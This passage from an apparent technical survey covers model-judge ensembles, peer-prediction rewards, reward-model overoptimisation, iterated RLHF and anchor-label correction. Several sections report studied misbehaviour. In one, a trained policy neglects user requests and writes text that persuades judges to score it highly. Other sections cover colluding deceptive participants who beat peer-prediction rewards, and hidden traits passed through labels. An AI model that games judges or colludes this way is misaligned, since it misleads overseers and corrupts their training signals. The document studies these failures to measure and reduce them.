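| Accuracy of each judge | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement between two judges | 68% | 90% |
| Accuracy inferred from agreement | 80% | 95% |
| Accuracy of a majority of three | 89.6% | 83.0% |
| Accuracy when all three agree | 98.5% | 83.5% |

The last two figures in the right-hand column depend on how the judges' errors overlap. If each judge is 80% accurate and each pair agrees 90% of the time, a majority of three could be right anywhere from 75% to 85% of the time. The low end occurs when at least two judges are wrong whenever any judge is, and a single judge is then more accurate than the vote.

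The formula can also underrate the only independent judge on a panel. Suppose two judges follow the popular answer as before, and a third is also right 80% of the time but makes unrelated mistakes. The first two agree with each other 90% of the time and with the third 68% of the time. The formula gives estimated accuracies of 95% for the first two and 70% for the third. A developer who weighted votes by these estimates would give the least weight to the only judge whose errors are independent.

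With three judges in the one-coin model, three accuracies can fit three agreement rates exactly, so the votes cannot show that anything is wrong. With four or more judges, the votes may reveal that some judges agree with each other too often, but not that all of them follow the same popular answer. *CARE* (2026) adds further hidden factors to the model, such as a taste for long answers that several judges might share, and shows that leaving such factors out biases the combined labels. Someone still has to decide which hidden factor represents quality and which represents the shared taste.

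Logical rules can expose some errors that judges share. In *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) used rules such as "an item can belong to only one of these categories". If every judge puts an item in two of them, every judge has made a mistake. They estimated accuracy to within a few percentage points on four datasets, without labels, by combining such rules with agreement between judges. This method would still miss a shared error that breaks no rule.

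### How far language models share errors

Language models share errors much more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

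These shared errors affect grading. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. With this method, a wrong answer is marked right if the judge made the same mistake, and a right answer is marked wrong if the judge got the question wrong. Each judge therefore tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar bias when judges graded written answers without a key. They measured the similarity of two models by

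$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that the two give the same answer and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is what it would be if they were equally accurate but independent. The correction matters because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions.

Across nine judges and 39 graded models, judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this is legitimate, since good models resemble good judges, but the effect persisted after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. In a separate comparison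 of 130 models, the mistakes of more capable models were more alike.

Later studies convert shared errors into an equivalent number of independent judges. If the average correlation between the errors of $n$ judges is $\bar\rho$, then

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

A panel of $n$ judges is equivalent to $n$ independent judges when their correlation is zero, but when their average correlation $\bar\rho$ is positive, it can never be equivalent to more than $1/\bar\rho$ independent judges, however many similar judges are added.

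In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The models' majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and a predicted 94% for independent judges with the same error rates. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while about 0.02% would be expected if their errors were independent. Dawid and Skene's method did slightly worse than the plain majority, at 70.7%.

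Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured newer judges on pairs of responses where the better one was known. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports the same measure for 21 model-prompt combinations that checked e-commerce labels.

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared-error example above | 3 | 0.69 | 1.26 |
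| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.18 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.41 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six frontier and five small open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.83 |

The equivalent number measures how much the votes add to one another, and does not predict accuracy. The majority vote of the GPT, Claude and Grok panel was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the more diverse panel of eleven. On a second dataset, about safety, the panel of eleven did better, with 71.3% compared with 68.0%. The panel in *SynthAVE* was more accurate than any of its members, but in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%. At least one of the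 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but nobody could tell which one without an answer key.

Some of the measured correlation may come from the reference labels. If 3% of them were wrong, judges with a measured accuracy of 92% and otherwise independent errors would show a correlation of about 0.33, because accurate judges would all be marked wrong on the mislabelled items. Kohli's sentence pairs also include many that people disagree about, so the models may share a defensible reading that differs from the label. However, the correlation was still high on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

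It is unclear why better models share more errors. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for item difficulty and found little change. They also tested whether GRPO training makes judges more alike, but the correlation among six small judges fell slightly. Goel and colleagues found that the trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models.

### Paying for informative agreement

So far the judges have had no reason to answer dishonestly, but payment can give them one. If a company pays two raters whenever their answers match, both can earn the full amount by always saying "yes". Economists have studied how to pay people for honest answers that nobody can check. One method, peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser described in 2005, pays raters for answers that help predict another rater's.

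Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied a version of this to language models. (Qiu is also the first author of the theory of coherence in the previous section.) One model's answer, $A_s$, is the source, and another's, $A_t$, is the target. A third model, called the expert, estimates the probability of the target answer with and without seeing the source. The source earns

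$$\log P(A_t \mid A_s) - \log P(A_t)$$

The independent judges from the first example show how this works. They are right 80% of the time, so an honest source's answer raises the expert's probability for the same answer from the target from 50% to 68%. The source earns 0.31 when the target matches and loses 0.45 when it doesn't. If the target is honest, the source's average score depends on what it does:

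| Source's strategy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Reports its own answer | +0.07 |
| Always says "yes" | −0.07 |
| Reverses its own answer | −0.21 |

Each judge therefore does best by being honest when the other is honest, which makes honesty an equilibrium. There are other equilibria. If both judges reverse every answer, they still match 68% of the time and earn 0.07, so the two-way ambiguity appears again as a second equilibrium. If both always say "yes" and the expert expects it, they earn nothing.

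Qiu and colleagues give a theorem that no equilibrium has a higher reward than honesty when everyone starts with the same beliefs about how answers are distributed. But the theorem only covers strategies where participants report their own answer or some transformation of it. Suppose two judges instead report whether the response is longer than 200 words, and half of all responses are. Their reports will always match, and each judge will get a reward of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, which is about ten times the reward for honesty.

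"Honest" in these theorems also means reporting what one believes, whether or not it is true. The judges with shared errors in the previous example are as accurate as the independent ones, but they agree with each other 90% of the time and would earn 0.37 for honest answers, compared with 0.07 for the independent judges. A policy trained on this reward would earn more by making the same mistakes as its peers.

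The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, asks each person for an answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. It rewards accurate predictions, and it rewards an answer for being more common than people predicted:

$$\log \frac{\text{actual share who gave the answer}}{\text{average predicted share}}$$

The average here is a geometric mean. People tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think, so each person should expect the group to underestimate the share who agree with them. In a large group, reporting that opinion honestly is therefore the best strategy if the others are honest and everyone starts from the same beliefs. As with peer prediction, there can still be equilibria in which people report dishonestly.

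The predictions can sometimes identify the right answer when the majority is wrong. Suppose 60% of people say that the jacket from the first section costs £84 and 40% say £80. Those who say £84 expect 90% of people to give that answer. Those who say £80 know that £84 is a tempting mistake and expect 70% to make it. The average prediction for £80 is about 16%, so its actual share of 40% is surprisingly high and it scores 0.95, while £84 scores −0.30. This works only if the people with the right answer also know how others go wrong. If both groups expected 50% to say £84, then £84 would score higher.

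Qiu and colleagues tested their method by first fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers with high and low peer-prediction scores. Four copies of Llama, one of them instructed to deceive, had written the answers. The expert had only 135 million parameters. This second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge. The same training had little effect on an ordinary Llama model, so the method seems to have restored knowledge the model already had.

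Small experts exposed deception better than large ones. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a capable expert can predict the target's answer by itself, so the source's answer makes little difference, while a weak expert relies on the source, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more. The trend also appeared with one of the models that Wen and colleagues trained to win approval.

The scores were less reliable as a guide to correctness. Their correlation with whether an answer was right was 0.19 when the expert had half a billion parameters and −0.16 when it had 7 billion. For an ordinary 7-billion-parameter judge, the correlation was 0.24. Averaged by subject, the scores' correlation with accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues advise choosing the expert by testing candidates on tasks with known answers.

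Collusion can also defeat the method. With a 7-billion-parameter expert and four participants, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when two or more participants were deceptive. The method was more resistant with a smaller expert, though results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive.

A second theorem allows participants and experts to start from different beliefs if there are enough of both. For example, if there are four possible answers and the two terms that measure variation in beliefs add up to 1, the formula requires about 720 participants and as many experts to limit the possible gain from dishonesty to 0.1 with 95% confidence. The theorem covers only a participant who deceives alone, not a group that coordinates.

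### What independence takes

Rewording the prompt, changing the order of the labels and sampling at a higher temperature barely affected the correlation in Kohli's panel. Asking the models to reason first raised it from 0.39 to 0.46. Choosing models from different companies does not reliably lower the correlation. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. But in Hossain and colleagues' study, frontier judges from different companies were about as correlated (0.42) as Google's Gemini models were with one another (0.40).

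Larger differences in ability did help. The errors of frontier models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07. People also seem to share fewer errors than models do. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would count as four to six independent ones on the same sentences, although the estimate treats all annotators as interchangeable.

Differences between models matter for training as well as for grading. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones that had already learned the task. The larger models improved more when their mistakes had differed from those of their labellers, and on average they ended up more accurate than their labellers. The most useful labeller for a policy may therefore be one that gets different things right, even if it is weaker overall.

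*Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) suggests looking for near-independence among advisers who have not communicated, or among methods with different designs or separate sources of information. Models trained on much the same web text do not fit that description well. Developers could train judges on different data from the start, but few have the means. Giving the judges different tools and different access to the facts is easier.

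For the contract summary, a model could read the full contract, a program could search it for the notice period, and a person could ask the lawyer who drafted it. The model might misread a clause, the program might pick up the wrong number, and the lawyer might misremember. These mistakes would be largely unrelated, so if all three checks gave 60 days, that would be strong evidence that the notice period is 60 days. Three models that read the same faulty summary of the contract could all give the same wrong answer, such as 30 days. Judges from three different companies could also agree on a wrong answer if their web searches all found the same mistaken page.

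## How a learned reward drifts from what it stood for

The panels in the previous section graded fixed sets of answers. In training, the policy changes its answers in response to the grades, so a reward that tracked quality at the start may stop tracking it even if the reward model stays the same.

Suppose a reward model is trained on people's choices between short summaries of contracts. During training, the policy starts to write summaries five times as long, so the reward model has to score text unlike its training data (distribution shift). The reward model also overrates some summaries of ordinary length, and training makes the policy produce more like them (selection for errors). Later, the developers use the finished policy to label data for the next reward model, which learns the policy's mistakes as if they were correct (inheritance). New labels on the policy's current outputs help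 with distribution shift, but they do much less to prevent inheritance if a model produces the labels.

### Selection for errors

Selection causes trouble even when the reward model's errors are random. Suppose its score is the true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed with an average of zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected quality of a completion with score $s$:

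$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

A completion scores highest in a large batch partly because it is good and partly because the reward model overrates it. If the noise in the reward model's scores has half the variance of the quality, a completion that scores 3 has an expected quality of 2, and the other point is, on average, noise.

In this simple model, more optimisation always raises quality, though by less than it raises the score. The model therefore can't explain a fall in quality, which Gao and colleagues think comes mainly from distribution shift. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model will give longer answers higher scores even after extra length has stopped helping.

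### The overoptimisation laws

Measuring this with people would have taken a very large number of labels, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model instead of people. This gold model, from the InstructGPT project, had 6 billion parameters. In each of 100,000 pairs of responses, it labelled the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for testing. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

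They then optimised a policy against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, they generated $n$ responses from the policy and kept the one with the highest proxy score, leaving the policy's weights unchanged. In reinforcement learning, they used the proxy's scores to update the weights. The gold model could easily score any number of outputs, so the researchers could track both scores as optimisation continued. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

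The size of the fall depended on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. With $d$ as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The score is zero at the start. A larger $\alpha$ means a faster early gain, and a larger $\beta$ means that the gain runs out sooner. For best-of-$n$, the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the peak is at

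$$d = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}$$

where the gold score is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. At twice this distance the whole gain has gone.

For best-of-$n$ the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so we can express the law in terms of the number of samples. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gold score peaks at 1 when $d = 2$, which takes about 147 samples. With 22,000 samples, $d$ is 3 and the gold score has dropped to 0.75. With about 24 million samples, it falls to 0.

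The same calculation for reinforcement learning gives a peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The two laws have different coefficients, and reinforcement learning needs much more divergence for the same gain, so $d$ is a poor way to compare the methods. The reinforcement learning law also can't be right very close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-$n$ law using results for up to 1,000 samples, and the law then accurately predicted the gold score for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, which suggests that they were more reliable on unfamiliar outputs. More labels also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Policy size mattered less, and the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

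In these experiments, the gold score at any given divergence was the same with or without the divergence penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, without building a reward model, can also overoptimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the scaling law for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4's preferences replace the gold score. Correcting for length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

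### How far a set of comparisons can take a policy

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how $\alpha$ and $\beta$ change with the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, approach the question through a limit on what any method could achieve. They assume that the true quality of possible responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ the permitted divergence and $p$ the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt, the average gain in quality is at most

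$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The logarithm appears because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and give no information about any others. The best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution is only about $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above the average. With $p = 1$, the limit is 3.8 standard deviations for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by 37%. The formula also suggests how much divergence to allow. If $K$ is well below $\log(pM)$, some of the data is wasted, and if it is well above, the policy is likely to exploit the proxy's errors.

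Aouad and colleagues tested the relationship with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. As the number of comparisons, $M$, grew from 600 to 300,000, the highest gold score rose roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, with an $R^2$ between 0.95 and 0.99. The fit stayed good when they added noise that changed a third of the labels, although a plain logarithm fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy.

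For each proxy, they used the gold model to find the number of samples at which the gold score peaked. A developer without a gold model would not know when to stop sampling. They also selected or reweighted responses that the starting policy had already written, rather than training a new policy.

### When the gold standard is fooled too

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the gold-model experiment to test whether a language model that reasons before it grades is harder to exploit than these reward models. The gold judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 responses on a scale from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict its scores.

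Some of these judges gave a score without reasoning first. Others were trained to reason before scoring, initially by imitating the gold judge's written reasoning and then with a reward for accurate scores. Each judge then supplied the reward for training three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters, in runs of up to 1,200 steps. The table gives each judge's agreement with the gold judge before policy training, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

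| Judge used in training | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold scores late in policy training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, score only, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning learned by imitation | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning learned by imitation | 89.3 | High |

Nearly every policy ended with a near-maximum score from the judge that trained it. With judges that only gave a score, the gold score rose at first and then fell, as in the 2022 experiments. A larger judge raised the peak and delayed the fall but did not prevent it. A divergence penalty did not prevent it either. A judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test set poorly predicted the gold scores of the policies it trained. The 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics agreed with the gold judge more often than the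 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, but led to much worse gold scores.

However, the policies with high gold scores had not learned to write good answers. Their gold scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from one policy and found that it consistently neglected the user's request and instead wrote text meant to persuade a judge to give it a high mark. The policy still fooled the gold judge after they added warnings about this to the judge's instructions. It also fooled GPT-4.1, which judges a public benchmark called Arena-Hard. GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much stronger model, about 90% of the time.

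The judges that had not imitated the gold judge's reasoning did not produce this result. Imitation probably passed on the gold judge's weaknesses along with its standards, so a policy that learned to exploit the imitating judge could also exploit the gold judge. From the scores alone, this looked like a success because the gap between the two judges' scores had closed.

A gold-model experiment therefore measures how far one model has drifted from another. Gao and colleagues listed this as the main limitation of their work, since their design does not measure any difference between the gold labels and what people want.

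### Retraining between rounds

An obvious remedy for distribution shift is to collect labels on the policy's latest outputs, train a new reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues used their law to predict the benefit. If the policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, and every round starts afresh with the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$, each round adds $(d/k)(\alpha - \beta\log(d/k))$ to the gold score. The total is

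$$R = d(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

so the rounds add $\beta d \log k$. Going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four, or from four to eight. The $\alpha$ term stays the same, because a new reward model has random errors of its own for the policy to select.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with small models. In each round, the policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model chose the better answer to each. The researchers trained a new proxy on these labels, then optimised a policy against it for 6,000 steps. In the first round, the gold score fell below its starting level once the divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model stayed above that level even at high divergence. Most of the improvement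 came in the first three rounds, and a small gap between the proxy and gold scores remained after the fourth.

The researchers got the best results when they trained each proxy on the labels from all rounds so far. Training on a random sample of those labels, no larger than a single round's, did only slightly better than training on the latest labels alone, so the amount of data seems to have mattered more than its variety. Averaging the proxies from different rounds had no clear advantage over using the newest one, although larger proxies benefited more from being combined.

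When each round continued training the previous round's policy, a better reward model often failed to repair a policy that had already overoptimised. In the third and fourth rounds, the policy's average gold score never rose above zero. Long training had made its outputs less varied, so there were fewer good alternatives for the new reward to reinforce. Restarting from the original model each round avoided this but lost the earlier progress.

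Retraining can also come too late. *CoRe* (2026), a study of video generators, found that a policy could exploit a fixed reward model within a few hundred updates, too quickly for rounds of relabelling to keep up. Its remedy is to refit the reward model continually on the generator's current samples.

Fresh outputs do not always reveal a reward model's weaknesses. In a conversation, a reward model scores each reply together with the policy's earlier ones, so it could detect that every reply starts with the same word. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) found that the reward model was still easy to exploit in this setting, and that the policy used some of the same habits as in single replies, such as asking several questions at once.

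### A policy that shapes its own reward model

Once the reward model trains on the policy's outputs, the policy influences what the reward model learns. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) analyses this loop as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model responds. Ordinary training treats the reward model as fixed. According to the paper, the policy may then keep exploiting the reward model's weak spots, and retraining on the resulting outputs can strengthen the errors instead of removing them. This could happen, for example, if a small reward model corrects its scores for the latest outputs but makes its scores for others less accurate, and the policy then moves on to those.

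A policy that took the response into account would avoid outputs that the reward model currently overrates, because the next round of training will mark them down. For a reward model trained to minimise squared error, a simplified version of the correction adds

$$-\gamma\,(r-U)\,\lVert\nabla_\phi r\rVert^2$$

to the reward. Here $r$ is the current score, $U$ is the true quality and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction. The last factor measures how much one training step on this output would change its score. An overrated output loses reward and an underrated one gains it. In practice nobody knows $U$, so Gauthier and colleagues also tried estimating the correction from the change in an output's score between two successive versions of the reward model.

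In a small simulation with a known optimum, the standard method came close to the optimum and then drifted away, while the corrected method reached it. Drift was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true quality. The researchers then trained a 1-billion-parameter policy for 500 rounds, treating another model's preferences as the truth, and had a third model compare the results on 817 questions. The corrected policy won 440 comparisons to 256 when the correction used the true preferences, but only 242 to 201, with 374 ties, when it used the estimate. The version that used the true preferences had more information when choosing which outputs to reinforce, so foresight alone does not explain its advantage.

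All of these language-model experiments kept the source of the labels fixed. If the labeller changes along with the policy, retraining brings the reward model closer to the labeller's current judgements, however those have changed. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other without outside grounding may settle on the same shortcuts. A policy rewarded for agreeing with itself is the extreme case, because its labeller changes with every update.

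### When each labeller learns from the last

Now suppose that people label the first dataset and get 5% of the labels wrong. A model learns from those labels and labels the next dataset, a second model learns from that one, and so on. Assume that each model repeats the errors it learned and also gets 2% of the remaining labels wrong. If $e_t$ is the error rate after $t$ generations,

$$e_{t+1} = e_t + 0.02\,(1-e_t)$$

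and after ten generations the error rate is $1 - 0.95 \times 0.98^{10}$, or about 22%. Now suppose that someone with access to the facts corrects a fifth of the errors in each new dataset before the next model learns from it. The rate becomes

$$e_{t+1} = 0.8\,\big(e_t + 0.02\,(1-e_t)\big)$$

which settles at $0.016/0.216$, or about 7.4%. The table also includes a version without corrections in which each model learns from all the earlier datasets together, including the human one.

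| Generation | Latest labels only | All labels so far | Latest labels, a fifth of errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (people) | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 6.9% | 6.9% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 14.1% | 9.3% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 22.4% | 10.4% | 7.2% |
| 20 | 36.6% | 11.6% | 7.4% |

A modest correction in every generation reduces errors more than better labels at the start do, because it removes new errors as well as old ones. Even if the first dataset had no errors, the error rate after ten generations without correction would still be 18%.

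The numbers are invented, and the calculation is simplified. A model trained on labels with random errors often learns the rule behind them and makes fewer errors than its teacher, so the 5% and 2% should represent consistent errors, such as a preference for confident summaries. New errors can also cancel old ones. If the labels are yes or no and each model reverses 2% of them in either direction, the error rate reaches 20% after ten generations and never exceeds 50%. Corrections must also cover every kind of error, and a preference for confident summaries will stay in the data if the person making the corrections shares it.

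A similar process affects the outputs themselves. Gauthier and colleagues compare their feedback loop with model collapse, described by Shumailov and colleagues, in which models trained on the output of earlier models drift away from the original data. Sampling error alone can cause model collapse, without any reward or exploitation. Suppose you draw 100 numbers from a normal distribution, fit a normal curve to them by maximum likelihood, draw 100 new numbers from the curve, and repeat. On average, each fit has 99% of the variance of the one before, so after 100 fits about 37% of the original variance is left. Rare values tend to disappear first, because many samples of 100 contain none of them.

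If we fit each new curve to all the numbers drawn so far, including the original ones, the average variance never drops below 98% of its original value, because each new batch is a smaller share of the total and changes the fit less. Keeping the original data prevents most of the loss here, just as it slowed the growth of errors in the table.

### Traits that pass through labels

A labeller can also pass on traits unrelated to the task. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a model to be obsessed with cats and then had it continue sequences of numbers. A second model, trained only on those numbers, sometimes came to prefer cats too. The researchers called this subliminal learning.

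In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect is fragile. LoRA reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning by keeping a model's weights fixed and training a small addition to them, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. In one test, a Qwen model named wolves as its favourite animal 8.9% of the time before training. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, it did so 50.4% of the time at rank 32 but only 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights.

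The effect also depended on the system prompt. Training used the model's standard one, which introduces it as Qwen. When the test omitted that prompt, the model named wolves only 12.9% of the time. Applying the trained addition only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt preserved most of the effect, so the preference was apparently tied to the context in which the model learned the numbers.

These objections apply to small open models. Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. OpenAI does not publish the details of that procedure, so Nief and colleagues could not test whether the same explanation holds for those models.

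In those experiments, the second model learned from text that the first had written. A judge that only chooses between two responses provides much less information, one bit per pair, but that may be enough. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) found that a biased judge could pass its traits to a neutral student this way. Most of its tests assumed access to the judge's exact probabilities, and its results with judges that write out a verdict are preliminary.

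*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that traits also pass from a judge model to a student through scores used as rewards in GRPO. The judge is a copy of the student's starting model, given a preference for an animal such as elephants. It scores lists of numbers or invented words that the student writes. Because any such training may change a student's preferences a little, the experiment trains a second student with a judge that prefers a different animal. It measures how much each student's preference for the first animal over the second has changed, then takes half the difference between the two changes. This cancels out effects common to both students, such as learning the format of the lists.

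Checking labels for accuracy may not detect this kind of transfer. When two responses are equally good, a judge can consistently choose the one that fits its own preferences without any single label being wrong. A preference for one company's products would matter more than a preference for elephants, but these experiments do not establish whether it would pass to a student in the same way.

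## Holding many model labels in place with a few grounded ones

In the previous section's invented example, correcting a fifth of the errors in each new dataset kept the error rate near 7%. Such corrections need grounded labels, and a developer may be able to get only a few hundred of them, alongside hundreds of thousands of model labels. The developer can use this small set, called anchor labels, to measure how far the model's labels are off on average, to change the labels or the judge that training relies on, or both. The theory is better developed for measurement, and includes a limit on how many grounded labels a judge can save.

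### Correcting an average

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a policy's contract summaries are accurate. A judge model grades 20,000 of them and accepts 66%. A lawyer checks another 200, drawn at random, and accepts 120. The judge accepts 130 of the same 200, so it overrates the policy by 5 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 61%. With $\tilde s$ for the judge's verdict (1 or 0), $s$ for the lawyer's, $N$ for the number of summaries that only the judge graded and $n$ for the number that both did, the estimate is

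$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde s_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j-\tilde s_j)$$

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) calls the correction the "rectifier" and uses it to build confidence intervals that remain valid even if the judge is poor. The approach works for medians and regression coefficients as well as averages.

A good judge makes the estimate more precise. Suppose a policy's true rate is 60% and the judge errs on 10% of summaries, equally often in each direction. The lawyer's 200 verdicts alone have a standard error of $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4/200}$, or 3.5 points. If the judge's verdicts are plentiful, nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the correction. The difference $s - \tilde s$ is zero for 90% of summaries, +1 for 5% and −1 for 5%, so its variance is 0.10 and the standard error falls to $\sqrt{0.10/200}$, or about 2.2 points. Without the judge, the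 lawyer would need to check 480 summaries to get the same precision.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved how large this saving can be. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones, no unbiased method can make a random sample of anchor labels worth more than

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

times its size. A method that reaches this limit gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative. If the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the policy is right, $\rho^2$ is at most one half. The judge can then at best double the value of the labels, so the developer still needs at least half as many as before.

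The table applies the formulas to four judges that each agree with the truth 90% of the time. Only the first is more accurate than the policy it grades.

| Policy's accuracy | Judge's errors | 200 labels are worth, plain estimate | 200 labels are worth, best weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Equally often in each direction | 480 | 536 |
| 90% | Equally often in each direction | 180 | 249 |
| 90% | Rejects some right answers, accepts no wrong ones | 200 | 360 |
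| 90% | Accepts everything | 200 | 200 |

In the second row, half of the answers the judge marks wrong are correct, so those marks are weak evidence. Here the plain estimate is less precise than one based on the lawyer's verdicts alone. The judge in the last row contributes nothing, like the careless grader in the first section.

Real judges mostly stayed within the limit. Dorner and colleagues used leading models of 2024 to grade other models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. The gain was less than a factor of two except when the graded model was much weaker than the judge. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 was used in place of experts to compare chatbots' answers, the gain came close to two in some cases. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts increased the gain slightly, but it was still less than two for graded models as good as the judge. The limit is higher when judging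 is easier than the task. A judge that makes a quarter as many mistakes as the policy could in principle multiply the labels by eight, but the judge in the first row has that ratio and multiplies them by only 2.7.

### What a corrected average leaves alone

The judge's bias can differ greatly between models, so each model needs its own anchor labels. A policy in training is a slightly different model after every update, so labels collected on its outputs at the start of a run go out of date, as a reward model does if nobody retrains it.

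Correcting the average also does not correct individual rewards. Subtracting 5 points from every reward leaves GRPO's update unchanged. A developer can use anchor labels in this way to tell whether the policy is still improving and when to stop, as Shafayat and colleagues did with 174 labels. To improve the rewards, the developer has to know which outputs the judge gets wrong.

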